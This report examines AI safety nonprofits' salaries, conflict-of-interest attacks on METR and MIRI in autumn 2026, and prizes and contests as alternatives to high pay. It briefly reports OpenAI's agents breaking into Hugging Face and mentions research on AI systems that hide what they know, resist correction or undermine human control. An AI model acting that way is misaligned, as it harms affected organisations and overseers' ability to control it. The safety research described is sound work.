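Yudkowsky's financial stake is the difference between his salary and what he could earn after changing his mind. If nobody else would pay him more than $150,000, he would lose about $450,000 a year by leaving. If OpenAI would pay him $810,000, the bottom of the range in the reply (counting the shares as a yearly award), he would gain $210,000. The argument therefore depends on whether his skills would transfer, and neither side offered much evidence about that.

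The timing also counts against the critic, because Yudkowsky had already been warning of catastrophe for about two decades when MIRI roughly tripled his pay in 2023. The raise can't have caused his views, though it could make them harder to give up. He would still have a reason to protect his job on $300,000, so the size of the salary strengthens the argument but isn't essential to it.

No donor is known to have left MIRI over the salary, and politicians are still willing to meet its staff. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by thezvi, quotes Soares on a meeting he arranged with one member of Congress in the autumn of 2026. Soares estimated that six members came, asking frantic questions.

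### METR and the Anthropic shares

The most widely read attack on METR didn't cite the pay figure of over $500,000 that was available in METR's job advertisements.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators such as METR much the same access as employees. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, claimed on X that METR's funding depends on Anthropic's success. He said Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into his foundation, Good Ventures, where they grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argued that METR can't risk damaging Anthropic because Good Ventures pays for the network of organisations around METR. He described METR as "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

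Bass's post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, warning that it had not checked whether the post was true. Some of the post has support. *Forbes* had reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025, and later estimated the holding at up to 0.8 per cent of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8 per cent is worth $7.7 billion, so Bass's figure seems to be the top of an estimate, not a known holding. He also claimed that the shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Outsiders can't check this, because the foundation's latest available tax return groups its private investments together without naming Anthropic.

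Moskovitz replied that the foundation owns all the shares and that he gets no personal benefit from them. Berger said the shares hadn't literally gone to Coefficient, which is legally separate from Good Ventures. Both statements may be true, but they don't answer Bass's point that the foundation will have less to give away if Anthropic fails.

The link between the foundation and METR is harder to establish. Coefficient and Good Ventures aren't among the more than a dozen supporters METR names, but the list ends by thanking "many others", so they could still be supporters. Open Philanthropy appears to have recommended about $1.5 million in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a team. METR's first large funding came from the Audacious Project, a scheme housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), this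 was about $17 million, roughly twice what METR spent that year. METR refuses money from the labs and their staff, but it uses a lot of free access to the labs' models. Tallinn, whose fund has recommended grants to METR, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Even if Bass is right about the money, METR's incentive to protect Anthropic is weaker than he suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Good Ventures provided half of METR's budget, Anthropic shares were half of the foundation's wealth, and a damning METR report cut the share price by a fifth. The foundation would lose a tenth of its wealth. If it reduced all its grants by a tenth, METR would lose 5 per cent of its budget. A donor who wanted to punish METR could cut much more, but Bass's post contains no evidence of such a threat.

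Gyges (2026) makes a stronger case in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, partly from METR's own disclosures. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. He also argues that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any powers METR has. Lower salaries wouldn't change the social ties and would probably worsen the staff shortage.

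METR's founder has argued that its independence requires competitive pay. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, she wrote that the labs' arguments about safety are getting more complex, so METR needs people who understand the latest research and might otherwise work at a lab. If donors made METR cut its pay for the sake of appearances, its staff might be less able to tell when a lab is wrong.

Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement with METR that September, giving it access to employees and internal transcripts. AFP's November account of the attacks on effective altruism mentions no congressional investigation of METR. It is too early to say how donors reacted, because METR had announced its $71 million in commitments before Bass wrote. (Protos doubled this to $142 million a year, which assumes that METR can keep raising money at the same rate.)

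### The political attacks of autumn 2026

Bass's post came six days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely shared warning about AI. DataRepublican, a critic of effective altruism, writes in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* that right-wing influencers on X suspected an organised campaign, that Bass traced the money to nonprofits such as METR, and that others who followed the money kept finding effective altruists.

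Newspapers took up the same theme. In the New York Post article *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, Barrabi (2026) connected METR to effective altruism and, through it, to Bankman-Fried. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) mainly criticized the groups' source of funding. One group under suspicion, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, but says that donors don't control its reporting.

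The administration attacked effective altruism's ideas. *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (Yáñez-Richards, 2026) reports that Defense Department accounts posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that a White House memo called the movement globalist and sectarian. AFP reports that the memo also accused the movement of putting shrimp before families, a reference to the movement's concern for farmed animals. The secretary of war called the movement "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, an *Economist* leader reprinted in Hindustan Times.

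Sacks had given up his formal leadership role on AI by April (Smith, 2026, *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*), but he remained an influential critic. His phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" hints that people are profiting from fear. But his reported complaints were that these groups push for regulation and that METR has ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic (El Destape, *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*). He would presumably object just as much if METR paid lower salaries.

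The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support for slowing AI. It listed the donors, former employers, marriages and housemates that connect METR, Redwood and several advocacy groups. It also pointed out that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, and that two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July had received donations from Anthropic.

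These details show that many of the people involved know each other, and that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. They don't show that anyone planned the larger sequence of events, which began when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, so the charge of a coordinated plot remains unverified. The Review doesn't report what any of these people earn.

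Critics on the left have focused more on the donors' wealth. The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* argues that the movement gives billionaires a moral excuse for opulence, though it accepts that this isn't true of everyone involved. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* had raised similar worries in 2024 about wealthy technologists bringing extreme ideas into politics. A reader who accepts these arguments might well dislike a $500,000 salary, but a modest salary wouldn't change the critics' minds about the billionaire who funds it.

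Some critics may have financial interests of their own. In *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, Lorenz and Johnston link several anonymous accounts that mock opponents of AI to a political fund with ties to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. If salaries were low, a campaign that exists to prevent regulation could easily mock something else.

The attacks haven't obviously reduced the field's funding. Coefficient's latest general grant to Epoch AI is dated October, after the worst of the headlines. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP, "We're on an up right now," and mentioned attendance at a New York conference that month, though his job gives him a reason to sound optimistic. thezvi, who shares many of the field's worries, thought the attacks were having less and less effect as politicians took more interest in AI risk. Coxon's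 resignation and the Hugging Face attack were also drawing attention to the subject, which could have hidden some of the damage.

In 2024 Good Ventures, the field's largest donor, withdrew from several unusual causes, including the welfare of digital minds. Moskovitz mentioned reputational concerns among his reasons, but these were about the causes themselves rather than the pay of the people working on them.

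### How often pay was the charge

The table sorts ten of the most prominent criticisms by their main target. Some are about the movement's ideas or political influence, so they don't fit any of the four kinds of complaint about money.

| Criticism | Main target | Did it depend on the size of pay? | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wytham Abbey | Property | No | Effective Ventures decided to sell |
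| Fellows in Congress | Source of money | No | None |
| RAND's appointments (Fox News) | Ideas and influence | No | None |
| Yudkowsky's salary | Conflict of interest | Partly | None |
| METR's funders (Bass) | Source of money | No | None |
| METR's social ties (Gyges) | Conflict of interest | No | None |
| Irreplaceable's organisers (Protos) | Source of money | No | None |
| Sacks, the White House and the Pentagon | Ideas and influence | No | None |
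| Alleged slowdown campaign (The Stanford Review) | Conflict of interest | No | None |
| A moral excuse for wealth (The New Republic) | Ideas and influence | No | None |

Only one of the ten criticisms depended even partly on how much somebody earned. Protos opened its attack on Irreplaceable with the organisers' $2,000 a week, but its complaint was that a supposedly grassroots campaign was paying its organisers at all and wouldn't name its donors. Irreplaceable's privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but doesn't identify the donors to either.

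Ozden's and Rosenfeld's warnings and the attack on Yudkowsky's salary all came from a forum that effective altruists run. Insiders seem to worry about pay more than outsiders do. This is slightly odd, because the movement began partly as a reaction against judging charities by their overheads and executive pay, as the philosopher Theodore Lechterman explains in The Standard's *Effective Altruism*.

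One in ten criticisms concerned pay, but that doesn't measure how often high pay leads to criticism, which is what an employer considering paying $500,000 needs to know. At MIRI, METR, Redwood, FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety and Constellation, only two people are known to have received nearly $600,000 in a year, and one of them, Yudkowsky, was criticised for it. Two people are too few to estimate a rate, and Yudkowsky may be an unusual case because he is the best-known pessimist in the field. Still, one in two is less reassuring than one in ten, even if the criticism doesn't seem to have harmed MIRI.

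The ten cases are also a hand-picked sample. Counting all the attacks on METR as one, or including more complaints from inside the movement, would change the proportions. The sample leaves out losses that never became public, such as someone who saw a salary and decided not to apply.

Modest pay may have prevented some criticism, and the record so far is consistent with that. No safety nonprofit pays a $2 million salary for critics to attack, and METR's current salaries won't be published with names until its 2026 tax return comes out, perhaps in late 2027. Critics ignored METR's job advertisements, which is some evidence that modest pay hasn't been protecting the field, but a salary range in an advertisement is less newsworthy than a named person's income.

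Critics in 2026 also had a better story than pay when they could connect a safety group to billions of dollars in Anthropic shares. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) put the next wave of money at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. As more of the field's money comes from people who own shares in the labs, critics will likely find it easier to question the source, even at nonprofits that pay badly.

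## Can the talent be had without very high salaries?

Critics have seldom attacked the size of salaries, but donors would still rather not pay $500,000 if something cheaper would bring in the same person. They could offer prizes, improve the job in other ways, hire in cheaper places, or hope that staff give some of the money back. Donors can judge these alternatives the same way they judge a salary, by whether they attract people who wouldn't otherwise come, what they cost, and how they look to the public.

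### Paying for results

Unlike a salary, a prize pays only for results. OscarD (2026), in *AI safety prizes*, argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict who will succeed but everybody can recognise a solution. A donor who can't tell whether the $500,000 candidate is worth the money could, in principle, offer a prize instead and let her compete for it with everyone else.

In autumn 2022 the think tank Rethink Priorities considered a contest that would offer tens of millions of dollars or more for answers to important questions in alignment. The main obstacle was that nobody had a question worth that much. A suitable question would have to be hard, interesting to very clever people and open to outsiders. Entrants would also need to know what counted as a solution, or they would be guessing what a handful of judges might like. Past prizes have often succeeded with engineering problems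 that have a clear test of success, such as working out a ship's longitude, but alignment researchers didn't agree on which questions mattered most.

The proposal includes a rough cost estimate by someone who spent about 16 hours on the whole project. Mathematicians may have spent 7 million hours over 20 years on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million reward. A decent alignment contest might attract 175,000 hours, so a $100 million prize would come to about $570 an hour. By comparison, the $500,000 candidate costs $250 an hour for a 2,000-hour year, and she would give the problem her full attention.

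The comparison understates the case for the prize, because a donor pays nothing if nobody wins. But the same estimate implies that the Millennium Prizes cost about $1 an hour, so money can't be the main reason mathematicians work on them. Grigori Perelman, who solved one of the seven problems, turned down the $1 million. A commenter on OscarD's post thought that a large prize matters less than pursuing possible entrants and giving them quick feedback. Another replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

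### The contests so far

Donors have been running smaller contests since 2017. The first, described on LessWrong's page *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, was meant to encourage better alignment work in general. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) asked for ways to get an AI system to report what it knows, a problem called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). AI Alignment Awards asked for ideas on how to stop systems from learning the wrong goal in training and how to keep them willing to accept correction. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get bigger. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran SafeBench, which rewarded new tests for AI risks, and reports the results in its *AI Safety Newsletter #53*.

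| Contest | Entries | Prizes | Paid out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 99 in four rounds | 17 | $50,000 | *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* |
| ELK | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | ARC |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | 11 | $55,000 | McKenzie and colleagues |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 7, plus 5 honourable mentions | Under $120,000 | AI Alignment Awards |
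| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | CAIS |

Together they paid out around $700,000 for about 600 entries, less than the $500,000 candidate would earn in 18 months. That figure excludes the organisers' time. A shortage of that time and a lack of prestige held back the AI Alignment Prize. Entries to that prize fell from 40 in the first round to 10 in the last. One reader suggested that newcomers gave up when they saw how polished the winning entries were, and admitted to having felt the same way.

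The Inverse Scaling Prize had modest results. Its rules were unusually clear, and the organisers checked each entry on models that the entrants couldn't test themselves. They offered up to $250,000 but awarded only the smallest prizes, of $5,000, because no entry met the criteria for a larger one. The winning tasks were still useful. In one, models had to repeat a sentence containing a spelling mistake, and larger models were more likely to correct it against instructions. On several tasks, even larger models then improved again, so researchers learned to be careful about predicting the behaviour of large models from that of small ones.

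A LessWrong user who looked back on the ELK contest a year later knew of no new proposal that anyone had considered incredibly promising. But according to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire, which is a much easier goal to meet. In the 2024 survey, EA organisations valued their preferred candidate for a senior job at about $455,000 more than the runner-up, so finding one such person would have justified the $274,000. ARC would still have had to pay that person a salary. Contests seem better at finding talent than at replacing pay. A commenter on OscarD's post recalled that the newsletter ChinaTalk had hired the winner of an essay competition as an editor.

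Prizes may also attract people employers wouldn't hire. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave a $50,000 first prize to an essay arguing that markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. Staff whose salaries depend on the funder might hesitate to make that argument.

### A question with a precise answer

In 2026 ARC launched a contest that largely avoids the problem of vague questions. Entrants write a program to estimate the average output of a small neural network with random weights, and the entry with the lowest error within a computing limit wins. The prizes total at least $100,000. ARC hopes that similar methods could one day show whether an AI system would undermine human control in unusual situations, without anyone testing every situation. But real AI systems are far larger and are trained, so even a perfect entry would leave most of the work of predicting their behavior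 undone. Researchers often have to move a question further from what donors care about to make it precise.

A precise score also gives entrants little reason to explain their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a review of entrants' methods, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that beat their own, nearly all undocumented. The review concludes that "score prizes reward silence". Far fewer than 1,405 people probably took part, since AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* shows that each team could submit 50 entries a day. ARC planned a separate prize for the best explained idea. Entrants in the ELK contest had been more generous. In the comments on ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, an earlier winner described giving a quarter of his prize to someone whose comment had helped him.

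ARC encourages entrants to use language models, partly to find out how much the models can contribute. That is a sensible experiment, but it makes high scores less useful to employers deciding whom to hire.

### How prizes look

Prizes are easier to defend in public because nobody can complain that a prizewinner was paid for doing nothing. OscarD adds that employees of AI companies could fund a prize and let independent judges choose the winners. Researchers might then worry less about how it looks to take the money, and critics would find it harder to claim that the donors controlled the researchers.

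However, a prize's judges can also cause embarrassment. A machine learning researcher estimated that the four judges of the AI Alignment Awards had one first-author paper between them at the field's top conferences. He thought other researchers would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior machine learning researcher to take its ideas seriously. The organisers replied that they had chosen some of the few people who had thought hard about these problems. Rethink Priorities expected a giant prize to attract far more scrutiny, and feared that a badly specified one would look like a frivolous waste of money.

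### The case against joining a pay race

*Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (Sanders and Schneier, *Nature*, 2026) argues that universities and "mission-driven labs" shouldn't try to match technology companies' pay. Sanders and Schneier think the companies believe an old legend about engineers who do the work of ten people. Science is a team effort, they write, and a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 found that larger collaborations had more impact. They also argue that good institutions outlast any individual.

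One proposal for attracting talent without very high salaries has three parts. The first is to stay committed to the public interest, as Swiss institutions did when they built Apertus, a language model whose code and data are open to everyone. The second is to support researchers at every level by raising pay for doctoral students and postdocs and limiting its growth for star professors. The third is to compete on intellectual freedom and public recognition instead of money.

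The evidence on teams doesn't really settle how much to pay their members. A paper by 20 people could easily have more impact than a paper by two but less impact per author, and one of the 20 might still have contributed far more than the rest. Sanders and Schneier also cite Google DeepMind as a strong institution, although it is a frontier lab that competes for the same expensive staff. But they are right that a star needs colleagues, and the $350,000 difference between the two candidates would give 35 doctoral students an extra $10,000 each.

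Some of those students would probably end up at the labs. Sanders and Schneier cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. A university that pays everyone about the same may therefore train excellent people and lose them just as they become most useful.

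AI safety may also have too little time to grow by training students. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 might finish in 2032, while Coefficient's Emily Oehlsen thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years. METR, which has 35 staff, needs people now who can work out what went wrong inside a lab. If Oehlsen is right, paying one experienced researcher a very high salary is better than funding 35 students who will qualify too late.

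This is a strong reply, though it applies less to postdocs, who have already trained and might stay in research for a modest raise. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, either. In 2025, Claire Zabel launched a team at Coefficient Giving that plans for it within the next few years, while the organization's other AI teams plan for a range of timelines. Coefficient Giving is large enough to pay for both the experienced researcher and the students, but a donor who can afford only one of them has to decide how soon the work is needed.

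### What else a job can offer

Sanders and Schneier recommend letting researchers publish, and cite studies which found that research jobs in industry attract people at salaries about 20 per cent lower if the employer allows it. If that held in AI safety, someone who wanted $625,000 for work she couldn't publish would accept $500,000 at a nonprofit that let her publish. The discount helps a nonprofit compete with a lab's base salary, but 20 per cent off an OpenAI researcher's estimated $1,965,000 in pay and shares still leaves almost $1.6 million. Some lab researchers can already publish safety work, so they would gain less from moving.

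A nonprofit could also offer computing power, such as a $150,000 salary plus $350,000 a year of computing for experiments. The total is the same as the expensive candidate's salary, but somebody who only wanted money would have little use for the computing. The offer would therefore favour committed researchers, as low pay is supposed to, while also improving their research. The salary would also look modest on the nonprofit's tax return. However, a theorist may not need the computing, it doesn't help a parent pay the rent, and a frontier lab has much more of it.

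It is harder to estimate how much salary people would give up for independence or a mission. Two researchers left labs for METR in 2026, perhaps because they wanted to examine AI companies from outside, but METR's high base salaries may also have persuaded them. The Zambian experiment, whose posters didn't mention pay, is better evidence that something other than the advertised salary can change who takes a job. An AI safety nonprofit might copy the career posters by telling candidates where its former staff now work.

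### Cheaper places, and money handed back

One forum commenter claimed that $150,000 a year would hire three top professors from Eastern European universities. At that rate, a $500,000 salary would pay for ten. Another was fairly confident that any top professor who asked for $50,000 a year to work on AI safety would get it immediately, but said that such people weren't applying. If so, the obstacle is that they haven't heard of the work or don't find it interesting, and offering them $500,000 might be a needlessly expensive way to get their attention.

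Low living costs don't always mean low pay. A third commenter pointed out that housing around Dallas costs a third to a fifth as much as in the San Francisco Bay Area, but people with the right skills can earn well over $150,000 there. New researchers also need supervision, which is scarce everywhere, and METR's investigators have to spend weeks inside the labs. Grants suit people who can work alone. The Alignment Project, a global programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had named its first 60 recipients when its total funding reached £27 million.

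Some staff give back part of their pay, as one Coefficient grantmaker did. This makes a general raise cheaper for donors, while newcomers with mortgages still get the full salary. A researcher who accepts $500,000 and donates $200,000 still appears on the employer's tax return at $500,000, while one who takes a voluntary $200,000 cut appears at $300,000. The cut looks better and leaves the money with the employer, but colleagues may feel pressure to take one too. That pressure would be hardest on people with children or debts, whom the high salary was supposed to help.

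### Founders who care more about problems than profits

*Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving's call for people to start new AI safety organisations, says the funder wants "people who care more about solving big problems than making big profits". The scheme's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that founders can pay themselves and their teams competitive salaries, though the earlier line could easily be read as a request to work for less. They also encourage anyone whose main hesitation is pay to get in touch anyway, because "it's usually a solvable problem".

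Coefficient doesn't give a salary figure, but the size of its grants limits what founders can be paid. A first grant is $200,000 to $2 million for 9 to 18 months. The smallest wouldn't cover one founder at $500,000 a year, since nine months would cost $375,000. The largest would cover two founders at that rate for 18 months and leave $500,000 for everything else. Later grants run from $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months, and then to $200 million or more, so a successful founder could afford almost any salary in this debate.

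Founders may even keep the chance of owning valuable shares, because Coefficient will consider public-benefit corporations, which are companies legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. Tailwind is therefore a poor example of finding talent without high pay. It chooses people for their commitment to the mission, but it also offers competitive salaries so that they can accept.

The search for founders is the cheaper part of the scheme. Before Tailwind, Coefficient Giving received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted done, such as better ways to track AI incidents. It sometimes designed a project itself and then looked for a founder, which worked well but took much more staff time than assessing applications. Tailwind adds talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

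Searching has an advantage over a general raise because none of the money goes to people who already have jobs in the field. If scouts cost $1 million and found five good founders who would otherwise have stayed at a lab (both numbers are invented), the search would cost $200,000 per founder, on top of their salaries. Tailwind opened only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge the founders. A hostile reporter could also mock an appeal that is aimed at people who don't care about profits but offers competitive pay.

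### Should employers publish what they pay?

An employer that does pay $500,000 can at least be open about it. The law requires some disclosure. California has required employers with 15 or more staff to include pay ranges in job advertisements since 2023, and US nonprofits must eventually disclose what their best-paid people earn. The employer's choice is mainly whether and how soon to explain the figures.

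An organization can easily be open about pay when its pay is low. A small nonprofit that runs an online hub for AI safety resources says on its *About us* page that it operates on about $100,000 a year. That covers one full-time salary, one part-time salary and some other costs, and volunteers do the rest of the work. The two salaries therefore average no more than $80,000 at a full-time rate. The page also has a section on the staff's lack of financial motivations, which METR could hardly include on its own site given its higher pay.

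If a high-paying employer published a scale that ties pay to the job, candidates who assume that nonprofits pay badly would also see that this one doesn't, and staff would have less reason to suspect favouritism. But a scale also shows everyone what their colleagues could be earning, and the resulting demands for raises can cost more than the original hire. It also makes hiring exceptional candidates awkward, unless the employer reserves the right to pay above the scale, as METR does.

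The few cases so far suggest that being open about salaries doesn't invite much criticism. Critics cited Yudkowsky's salary, which came from a tax return, rather than the salaries METR advertised. This doesn't prove that explaining his salary would have protected him, but an employer whose top salaries will become public anyway loses little by explaining them first.

Given the psychology research on sacrifice, an employer explaining a high salary should probably start with what the researcher turned down, but that works only if she had a higher-paying offer. If her best alternative paid $200,000, the employer would have to defend a $500,000 salary by pointing to her work.
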